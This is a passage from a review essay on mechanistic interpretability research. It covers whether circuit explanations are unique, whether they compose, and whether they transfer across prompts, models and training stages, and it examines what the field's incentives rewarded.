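The first term is the explanation's complexity and the second measures how unfaithful it is. Instead of minimising the sum, they fix how much error is acceptable and look for the least complex explanation within that limit. Complexity depends on the reader, since a chemist needs fewer words than a child to understand "oxidation". They therefore prove an upper limit that is easier to work with:

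bits for the explanation ≤ bits for the wiring + bits for the parts + bits for translating the parts into human terms

Only the translation term depends on the reader. As an illustration, they calculate the other two for an invented classifier that takes 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours. Each box or wire costs 16 bits and each weight costs 8:

| Division of the classifier | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
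|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Separate boxes for animal and colour, sharing some hidden values | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| The same, but the colour box no longer reads the shared values | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

Splitting the single box adds 112 bits of wiring but saves 384 bits of weights. Removing the unneeded connection saves another 80 bits and leaves two mechanisms that can be explained separately.

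The paper's other main result is a rule for when such a rewrite is worthwhile. The rewrite must save at least as many bits on wiring and parts as it adds for translation. If the last step had made the colour box 100 bits harder to explain, it would not have been worthwhile. The rule follows from rearranging the definitions, and it concerns the upper limit, so satisfying it does not guarantee that the best explanation gets shorter. Gauderis and colleagues show that shorter wiring and parts always satisfy the rule if the code gives its shortest descriptions to the parts people find easiest to understand, but someone would first have to find out which parts those are. Gauderis and colleagues also argue that compression and human understanding often go together, but they report no experiment on a trained network.

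The scheme clarifies what existing methods leave out. A transcoder must match one block of a model at a time, so it cannot represent a mechanism that spans several blocks. An attribution graph only has to match the model's overall output, so it can span blocks, but its nodes need not correspond to any particular part of the original model.

### How errors in the parts accumulate

According to Gauderis and colleagues, reconstructing every component necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true if each reconstruction is exact. If each is only accurate to within a tolerance, the error in the whole also depends on how later components change the errors they receive, and the paper gives no bound on the total error.

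A hypothetical network has four parts in a chain, each of which triples its input. Each part is explained as computing 3x + 0.1, which is 0.1 too high. Starting from 1, the network produces 3, 9, 27 and 81, but the combined explanation predicts 3.1, 9.4, 28.3 and 85. The error grows because each step triples the previous error and adds 0.1. If the network outputs "yes" only when the final value is above 83, the combined explanation wrongly predicts "yes", even though the explanation of each part is off by only 0.1 for any given input.

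In general, if every part multiplies its input by k and each explanation is off by ε in the same direction, the error after n parts is:

total error = ε × (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹)

| Number of parts | Error if each part triples its input | Error if each part halves its input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.1875 |

If each step halves the error it receives, the error never reaches 0.2, however long the chain is. The same tolerance for each part can therefore be safe in one network and useless in another. Researchers have to measure the whole explanation's error as well as each part's, as Ameisen and colleagues did for attribution graphs.

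### Several explanations can pass the same test

More than one explanation of a network can pass at the level of both the parts and the whole. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the alternatives in a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. When they labelled the neurons in these subnetworks with logical operations such as AND and OR, each subnetwork had, on average, about 536 sets of labels consistent with its activations.

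Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for places where the network might implement them. Each algorithm had placements that passed every interchange intervention, 159 in total. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, at least up to four operations, so a model with many tasks may allow fewer alternatives. They acknowledge that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should demonstrate that it does.

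In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind UNPACK, looked for alternative circuits for the same task in GPT-2. Their method finds one circuit by training a switch for every connection, then searches again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's connections. On Wang and colleagues' task of choosing the right name, it found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one every time, but the two shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. On eight other benchmark tasks, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%.

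Twenty searches on the name task produced circuits with only 11 connections in common. From these, Chen and colleagues extracted a chain of three connections that by itself chose the right name 86.7% of the time. No single connection in the chain was essential to the full model, since cutting any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Cutting two reduced it to about 31%.

They attribute the variety to the enormous number of possible circuits. If the connections' contributions to the answer roughly add up, different sets of connections can reach nearly the same total, just as 5 + 2 and 4 + 3 both make 7. The totals can also differ, as long as each is large enough to favour the right name.

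The size of the disagreement depends partly on how much a circuit must reproduce. Chen and colleagues used a second search method and first scored circuits only on whether they preferred one name to another, which is a loose requirement. The least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. When circuits had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, the figure rose to 34%. Chen and colleagues attribute the greater overlap to the stricter target, but it could equally be evidence that some of the extra circuits perform the task without working much like the model. Even a 34% overlap is far from a unique circuit. Chen and colleagues still consider the circuits meaningful, but no longer think researchers should call any of them *the* mechanism.

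### Maps that do the work themselves

Causal abstraction has a further weakness, because the map between algorithm and network can itself perform the computation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that:

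- one can list the possible inputs;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- every layer can lead to every output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

For example, suppose the adding network adds y and z first and never computes x + y. Each input produces different activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify those for (4, 5, 6), compute 4 + 5 = 9 and label them "partial sum 9". After the swap into (1, 2, 3), the map converts the result into whichever activations make the network output 12. The test succeeds even though only the map computes x + y.

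Sutter and colleagues then showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They trained reversible neural networks as maps for small language models with random weights. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on the name task, even though these models cannot do the task. On a simpler task, judging whether two pairs of items match, it exceeded 80% for a random network. The choice of map also affected conclusions about trained networks. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activation space, the variables seemed easier to find in early layers than in the third, but this difference disappeared with the more powerful maps.

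The situation is similar for simpler methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Their standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, so it found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. In the interpretability paper, probes trained on BERT's activations to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones did much better than guessing at every layer. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, because the words of a review carry much of the information before the model processes them.

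### Restricting the maps

The most direct reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple maps. Linear maps cannot solve arbitrary tasks by themselves. In the largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the name task, whereas the most powerful map was nearly perfect from the start of training. But the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task. Restricting maps to linear ones also assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and researchers have found some variables that are stored nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

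Another check is to test the maps on new material, and the powerful maps failed on sentences whose names had not appeared in training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited examples or that it will work on new ones. A map that has memorised names is therefore easier to detect than the theorem alone suggests, if the test set differs enough from the training set.

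### Preferring the shortest account

Gauderis and colleagues would choose the shortest of the remaining explanations. This excludes needlessly complicated ones and, if the length includes the map, also penalises a map that performs computation attributed to the algorithm. More than one explanation may still remain. In the XOR experiments, neither simplicity nor using the fewest connections singled out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.

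*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which the shortest explanation is wrong. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. A circuit that keeps only A reproduces the network's output for every input, and so does one that keeps only B. These are the two shortest circuits, and they are equally simple by any measure because A and B are interchangeable.

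Interventions can show which circuit is correct. If we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the longer circuit, with both neurons, predicts every result. In a large network, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

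### Stating what the explanation is supposed to do

The same paper recommends that researchers specify the questions an explanation must answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and how to measure error. For the two-neuron network, three possible circuits correctly answer "what is the output for each input?", but only one of them also answers "what if someone sets A or B?" Adding questions never increases the number of explanations that fit perfectly, and allowing more kinds of explanation never reduces it. If several remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of only the one the method found.

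It also recommends running the same analysis on randomised networks and calculating:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If the trained network scores better than all 20 random ones, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. This comparison would expose the perfect alignments with untrained language models, but it cannot distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network and fail on the random ones.

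Whether that matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Either short circuit is enough to predict the two-neuron network's answers, but stopping the network from ever outputting 1 requires the full circuit, because B still produces that output after A is deleted.

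## Whether a mechanism found in one place holds in another

An explanation that passes every test on one network and one set of sentences can still fail on a different network or set of sentences. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the universality hypothesis, which is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

The value of a catalogue of features and circuits depends on the hypothesis that similar ones form in different networks. If it holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and look up its entries in every new network. If it is mostly false, they would have to focus on a few models that matter to society and hope that these stop changing every year. *Zoom In* also allows for cases in between, where some lessons transfer and others don't.

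In 2020 the evidence was anecdotal, as the paper acknowledges. Researchers had found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse patterns, in GoogLeNet, AlexNet and other image networks. Correlated neurons in two networks would not show that the networks share a feature, because a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies can be correlated while responding to different things. A proper test would establish what a feature responds to in many models, then check whether similar weights connect it to other features in each.

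Researchers have mostly treated universality as a single yes-or-no question, according to *What, Where, and How* (2026). In its comparison of code models, the answer depended on the aspect compared. For example, the ranking of how much languages share carried over between models, but the amount did not. Rewording the task can also make a claim about a circuit fail within one model.

### New wordings of one task

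Circuit searches usually average each connection's importance over a set of examples and keep the top-ranked connections. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that this procedure returns one circuit even if the model handles half of the examples differently. They studied GPT-2 small, a Llama model and a Qwen model on four tasks: identifying indirect objects, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. In entity binding, a model might read that the map is in box A and the coin is in box B, and then have to complete "Box B contains the".

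Their faithfulness score has the same form as the one Arora and colleagues used for verb agreement, so a circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit. In the empty circuit, however, all the activations come from an altered prompt, whose right answer is a chosen wrong answer to the original prompt. Suppose the preference for the original prompt's right answer over this wrong one is 4 in the full model and −4 in the empty circuit. A circuit with a preference of 3.44 then scores (3.44 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.93. A circuit that favours neither answer scores 0.5, even though it doesn't do the task at all. Scores above 1 and below 0 are also possible.

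Rai and colleagues first mixed two tasks on purpose. In Llama 3.1 8B, they looked for one circuit on addition, one on entity binding and one on an equal mixture of the two:

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each separate circuit fails on the other's task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit for that task. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% are in both separate circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. The mixed circuit is largely a combination of two mechanisms, but someone who saw only its scores could mistake it for a single mechanism.

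To see whether a single task can hide the same kind of mixture, the researchers wrote 32 variants of the four tasks. The variants differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter, but the task stayed the same. The researchers found a circuit for each variant on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from another variant. They counted a transfer as a failure if the borrowed circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than chance would explain:

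| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Many pairs also share a variant, which makes them less informative than 136 independent tests. Still, only the repeated-sequence circuits transferred every time.

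In Qwen2.5 7B, changing only which list item the prompt asked about made a circuit much less faithful. A circuit found on questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The overlap in connections was 0.60–0.76 between circuits for neighbouring positions and 0.41 between those for the first and eighth. This suggests that the mechanism changes gradually with position more than it switches to a different one.

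One-way transfer, the most common result, is harder to interpret. One variant's mechanism may include the other's. For instance, a Llama circuit found on one group of three-number sums also worked on two-number sums, but the circuit found on two-number sums failed on the three-number ones. Or the two mechanisms may be distinct but overlap.

Rai and colleagues propose first grouping the examples by which connections matter for each one, and then searching for circuits. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, this largely separated the two variants, and in four cases different circuits clearly covered different variants. For the remaining pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

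The parts of a circuit can carry over to a new wording even when the explanation does not. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. On the usual account, the circuit finds the repeated name and suppresses it, so it should fail when both names are repeated. They therefore used sentences like "After Mary and John went to a shop, Mary was tired. John handed some milk to", and others in which the right name appears three times. Their measure of faithfulness is simpler, the circuit's preference for the right name divided by the full model's:

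| Times the right name appears | Full model's preference | Circuit's preference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The ideal score is 1, but on the new sentences the circuit did better than the model it was meant to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers test circuits, which is by replacing everything outside the circuit with average activations. Here, that cuts the paths from the repeated "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition. Only the second "John" still reaches those heads, so the circuit suppresses "John" and gets the right answer.

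When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered sentences, they found all the original heads and some added connections. The overlap in connections was 92% for two mentions and 85% for three. They concluded that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The circuit's parts do, but the rule "suppress the repeated name" doesn't explain how the full model selects a name when both are repeated.

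### Recurring across examples, but not only for one task

Li and Subramani, who looked at individual examples, call a circuit consistent if the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specific if those parts matter more for that task than for others. They used six tasks, including addition, logic, identifying indirect objects and science questions, with 1,000 examples per task.

They took the highest-scoring 10% of units as the circuit for each example, and the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits as the circuit for the task. Consistency is then:

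reuse = average share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit

If an example's circuit has 30 components and the task's circuit contains 27 of them, reuse for that example is 0.9. To measure specificity, the researchers deleted a task's own circuit and then, separately, the circuits of the other five tasks. The specificity gap is the extra loss of accuracy from deleting the task's own circuit, in percentage points. They did this with both EAP-IG and RelP:

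| Units | Median reuse, EAP-IG | Median reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks recur across examples, but deleting another task's circuit harms performance on a task nearly as much as deleting its own. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but few of their neurons recur across examples. The difference in specificity may be partly because an MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks that use different neurons in a block still share the block. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across examples.

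In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads attended mainly to the start-of-text marker in every task. Such components may be necessary for an answer without explaining how the model solves any particular task. Li and Subramani suggest that the shared components could be worth studying for their own sake, since reusable operations may be what allows a model to generalise.

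Circuits for different tasks may also overlap heavily because a discovery method tends to select certain components regardless of the task. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had more in common than the circuits EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task.

Earlier researchers had interpreted shared components more optimistically. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the indirect object task with one about coloured objects, in which a prompt might list a blue pen, a red cup and a green hat and then ask for the cup's colour. Of the 32 attention heads in GPT-2 medium that were most important for either task, 25 were important for both. Merullo and colleagues concluded that a fairly small number of general building blocks might explain much of what language models do.

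Li and Subramani object that shared components may just be ones that every task needs. This objection somewhat weakens the evidence from the count of 25 heads, but it weakens the other evidence less. Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, whereas most of the components common to all tasks in Llama were MLP blocks. They also noted that a circuit others had found in GPT-2 small for choosing a later year shared essentially no heads with that model's indirect object circuit.

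Merullo and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from an intervention on GPT-2 medium, which answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Heads that suppress the wrong name in the indirect object task were active, but they spread their suppression over all the colours, including the correct one. When the researchers adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave as it does with names, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Later heads also changed as expected from the indirect object circuit, which is hard to explain if the two tasks share only general machinery.

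Other researchers have tried to separate general components from those that only related tasks share. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports that circuits for one kind of relation transfer better to closely related kinds. When the researchers excluded heads that also belonged to a circuit for all the relations, the average effect that the circuit for a family of related relations recovered fell from 1.306 to 0.959. General heads therefore accounted for some of what looked like a mechanism specific to the family, but a substantial effect remained without them.

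*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reads the studies by Merullo and Nainani as showing that mechanisms can be reused, but cautions against assuming that a mechanism will or won't be reused in a new setting. That seems right, since sequence circuits transferred every time, while circuits for indirect objects usually did not transfer in both directions.

### Other models and stages of training

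Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, are the best candidates for a universal mechanism. In 2022 Anthropic proposed that they are the main mechanism by which models learn from examples in a prompt. They tend to form early, after roughly two to five billion tokens of training, in models of very different sizes.

Induction heads in different models correspond in four of the five ways Trott describes: they have the same function, sit at a similar relative depth, appear at a similar time in training and have the same connection to a previous-token head. The fifth way is to occupy a similar region of weight space. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott knew of no one who had investigated this for induction heads. Successor heads, which raise the score of the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, also recur in several models, according to *Measuring Affinity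 between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026).

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, with copies saved at many points over 300 billion tokens.

The functions of individual heads changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, a head in layer 4 began copying the right name in the indirect object task after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, a successor head in layer 5 lost its function just as one in layer 11 strengthened. The model's performance stayed about the same, so other heads had evidently compensated.

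To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out the indirect object circuit at the end of training and measured how important each of its three steps was at earlier points. For example, they measured how much of the influence on the name mover heads came from the heads that determine which name they avoid. At each point they used the heads that filled these roles at the time. Once the circuit had formed, the scores were stable and generally above 50%, and they were above 70% for the heads that directly affect the answer. A claim about the three steps would therefore have remained true during training, even though a claim naming a particular head in layer 4 would have become false.

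The same steps accounted for the task in larger Pythia models, although their circuits included duplicate token heads, which the 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacked. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 on the four tasks studied. Tigges and colleagues stress that all the models came from one family and that the tasks were simple enough for small models to do. Harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

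Trott ran a related test on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine random starts for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Trott measured the average share of attention each head gives to the previous token. In all four sizes, strong previous-token heads began to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. A single curve of their development explained 95% of the variation across all runs and sizes. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and reached a higher peak.

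The depth of these heads varied more. In the smallest model, for example, they tended to appear in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attended, so the study doesn't show that they had the same effect on the output. The agreement in timing may also depend on the models having been trained on the same text. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models may learn skills in order of how often they are needed to predict the text, so different text could change the timing.

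Mechanisms differ more between model families. *Beyond Patching* (2026) locates the heads that many tasks share in the first three layers of GPT-2 small, but in the middle and late layers of Pythia 160M. Noisier measurements in Pythia may partly explain the difference. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares models with about a billion parameters and reports that the indirect object task relies on different heads and different types of attention pattern across them. Even heads of the same type can have opposite effects. Heads that lower the score of an already likely word work against the correct name in GPT-2 small, but mostly suppress the wrong name in Pythia.

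Further training can considerably change a mechanism in a model. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied two seven-billion-parameter models that others had retrained to fill in masked words instead of generating text from left to right. They compared the 1,000 most important connections before and after retraining, on examples that both versions got right.

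Kong and colleagues' overlap scores imply that, on the indirect object task, about 320 connections stayed the same after retraining in one model and 160 in the other. On a puzzle that requires using arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target, the scores imply that only about 16 and 62 connections stayed the same, and the average depth of the important components moved from layer 16 or 17 to layer 5. They conclude that retraining mostly preserves mechanisms for tasks that depend on the preceding text and reorganises those for tasks that depend on the whole sequence.

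The change in depth supports this conclusion better than the overlap does. Filling in a missing phrase depends on text on both sides, yet one model kept about 370 connections on that task, more than it kept on indirect objects. But the important components moved earlier, from layer 14 to layer 4.

### Comparing two models without explaining either

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test for whether two models use the same algorithm. The test does not require a description of both models, which such a comparison would normally need. The paper defines two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. It compares sets of networks because, as Méloux and colleagues found, one circuit can fit many explanations and one explanation can fit many circuits.

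For models A and B, the test works as follows:

1. Make two variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit for the task. The variants should still solve the task in the same way as the original.
2. Check whether the activations of one A variant are closer to those of the other A variant or to those of a B variant. Closeness means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other.
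3. Do the same starting from a B variant, and repeat the whole procedure many times.

Each round has two comparisons, and a "win" means that a variant was closer to its own sibling. The result is:

congruity = 1 − |wins per round − 1|

If the models work differently, siblings should always be closer, which gives two wins per round and a congruity of 0. If the models work the same way, siblings should win about half the time, which gives one win per round and a congruity of 1. Thirteen wins in ten rounds would give a congruity of 1 − |1.3 − 1| = 0.7.

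Sun and Toneva first tested the congruity score on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted duplicates. They turned each program into 100 different networks. Networks from the same program had high congruity, while the average between sorting and counting networks was 0.01. The average across the whole sorting group was 0.43, so the score also reflected partial similarity.

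On the indirect object task, average congruity was 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier work in which researchers examined the circuits directly. If the result is reliable, researchers could learn how the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia does this task by studying the 160-million-parameter one.

However, the test requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so researchers must first find a circuit in both models. Some pairs of models from different families also scored higher for reasons Sun and Toneva could not explain.

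They also proved limits on how far apart two explanations can be, given the difference between the models' activations. In simplified form:

distance between explanations ≥ (difference in activations − error terms) / (1 + sensitivity)

distance between explanations ≤ difference in activations + error terms + spread

Sensitivity is how much a small change in the circuit can change the activations. Spread is how much networks that implement the same explanation can differ. A vague explanation, such as "chooses the right name", fits very different networks and therefore has a large spread. The upper limit is then so high that similar activations are weak evidence that the models share an explanation. The proof also assumes, among other things, that linear maps capture the relevant similarities.

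### Whether one model is enough

Someone auditing a single deployed model may not care whether its mechanisms exist anywhere else. Trott considers the objection that interpretability should describe individual models, as a biographer describes individual lives, and replies that interpretability researchers do aim at general claims. This does not show that they need general claims. A better reason to seek them, which Trott takes from *Zoom In*, is that interpretability becomes far more manageable if findings carry over. However, *Zoom In* also says that the study of circuits could survive if universality turned out to be false.

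Studying a single model solves only part of the problem. An auditor still has to know whether a circuit found on test prompts also applies to what users will write, and all the failures that Rai and colleagues found occurred within one model. Developers also keep training their models, after which a circuit identified by its attention heads may be out of date.

Automation might make transfer between models less important, since a program could search for circuits in each new model from scratch. Trott answers that researchers would still need a way to describe how models resemble one another. Current automated methods also often give conflicting results for the same task in the same model.

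### Causal assumptions

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers should decide in advance what quantity they want to know and what evidence could determine it. They use the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which distinguishes three kinds of question. For a chatbot that refuses harmful requests, these might be:

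- **Association:** do the activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses? If so, one can read refusal from that layer, but the layer need not cause it.
- **Intervention:** does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? If so, the layer affects refusal under the tested conditions, though perhaps not with a new jailbreak.
- **Counterfactual:** on a particular prompt where the model complied, would a given change have made it refuse? An answer applies to that one run and doesn't by itself extend to other prompts.

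Evidence that answers one kind of question does not answer the next. Even evidence of the right kind may fit several explanations, a set that Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class. For example, deleting a circuit is an intervention, but a resulting fall in performance doesn't rule out another circuit that does the same job.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported. This result depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes". They acknowledge that some of these verbs may be conventions of the field, and they do not treat the papers' findings as unreliable.

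Causal theorists call a result transportable if it carries over to new conditions. An effect measured on one set of prompts can be expected on another if the two sets don't differ in anything that changes the effect. In Qwen's entity-binding task, the position of the item changed the effect. A test with questions only about the first item could not have shown this, however many prompts it included.

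A more pragmatic view is that this much theory is unnecessary. In 2025 Nanda and other researchers argued for choosing practical test tasks that advance an important goal, and judging methods by their results on those tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also pass the test but fail at the real goal. They cite the poor results of Kantamneni and colleagues' feature probes on unfamiliar texts, and argue that stating the assumptions beforehand would make such failures predictable.

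They have not yet shown this where it would be most useful. They list as an open question whether causal criteria can predict, before somebody edits a model, which prompts the edit will work on. Until someone answers it, researchers have to guess which differences might matter and test prompts or models that have them, as Nainani and colleagues did by repeating a second name.

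## What researchers were rewarded for

The third premise of the 2018 complaint was that researchers were under no pressure to make their methods general or composable. Researchers are under such pressure if they lose something when their results fail to carry over or fit together. For example, they might rank lower on a benchmark (a shared test for comparing methods), or reviewers might reject a paper that tests its method on only one model. People who rely on an explanation might abandon it when it fails on new inputs. Shared software might make it inconvenient to publish a method that doesn't work with any other.

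The best counts date from 2023 and later, so they are only indirect evidence about 2018. The premise looks too strong in one respect, because "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" had derived integrated gradients from general axioms a year before the complaint.

### What the conferences published

Moshkovitz, Srinivas, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, counted what papers on explaining models claim to do. They searched the abstracts at six meetings of the three main machine-learning conferences, held between 2023 and 2025, for words such as "interpretable". Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, removed papers that were not mainly about explaining models, which left 617. It then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each one:

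| What the paper claims | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Its main contribution is a new method | 77% |
| It tests the faithfulness of its explanations | 56% |
| It is mainly about theory | 20% |
| It proposes a new measure for evaluating explanations | 17% |
| It formally defines interpretability or explainability | 11% |
| It includes a study with human users | 11% |

Between 75% and 80% of papers at each of the six meetings had a new method. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. Because the sample was so small, the true rate of agreement could be from about 70% to 96%.

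Errors of this size matter more for some figures than for others. Suppose the model was wrong 12% of the time on every question, whether the true answer was yes or no. It would find formal definitions in 12% of papers even if none contained any, so the reported 11% could consist entirely of mistakes. The reported 77% for new methods would imply a true share of about 86%, since 0.88 × 86% + 0.12 × 14% is roughly 77%. It would still be true that most papers propose methods and few define their aims, but the exact figures might be wrong.

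The count covers published papers, so it is only weak evidence of what reviewers rewarded. If most researchers submit new methods, most published papers will contain new methods even if reviewers have no preference. None of the 20 questions covers whether a paper tried its method on a second model or combined it with another method, and a new method may also be very general. The count does support the complaint of Moshkovitz and colleagues that researchers developed methods before settling what the methods were for, which makes results hard to compare or accumulate. They aim this criticism mainly at methods meant to help users, and exempt research on model internals whose purpose is scientific understanding.

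### What users chose

The same team surveyed people who had used such methods in a recent project. Of the 43 who answered, nine had used only models simple enough to understand directly, so the main results cover the other 34, of whom 24 were academics. Respondents could give several reasons for choosing their method. Eighteen said that it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 that it was popular, and only 10 that rigorous research supported it.

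Feature attribution, which includes saliency maps, was the most common choice. The 24 people who used it named 16 different techniques, so few of them could have compared their results directly. Fifteen of the 34 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of these assumed they were because they matched their expectations. Even so, 26 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people with good experiences may have been more likely to take part.

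The sample is too small to say much about users in general. If its answers are typical, users press researchers to make methods general in the sense that they run on any model with little preparation, because such methods are easy to adopt. They press much less for evidence that an explanation holds for new inputs, because many users would not know how to check.

### What reviewers asked for

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, blame incentives more directly. They want to judge interpretability research by whether it changes a decision someone makes outside the field. They think novelty alone can get a paper accepted, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Researchers elsewhere in machine learning usually have to beat earlier methods on an established benchmark, but interpretability has no agreed measure of success.

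This is the judgement of experienced researchers, and few measurements support it. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who marked them as insufficiently actionable. This shows that reviewers will ask for practical value when it is the meeting's theme, but it is little evidence of what they ask for at ordinary conferences.

The organisers of BlackboxNLP (2026), an annual workshop on analysing language models, make a point closer to the 2018 complaint. They write in their call for papers that work that repeats published analyses and extends them to other models and datasets is "typically challenging to publish". If they are right, researchers who tested in this way whether results generalise risked having nowhere to publish.

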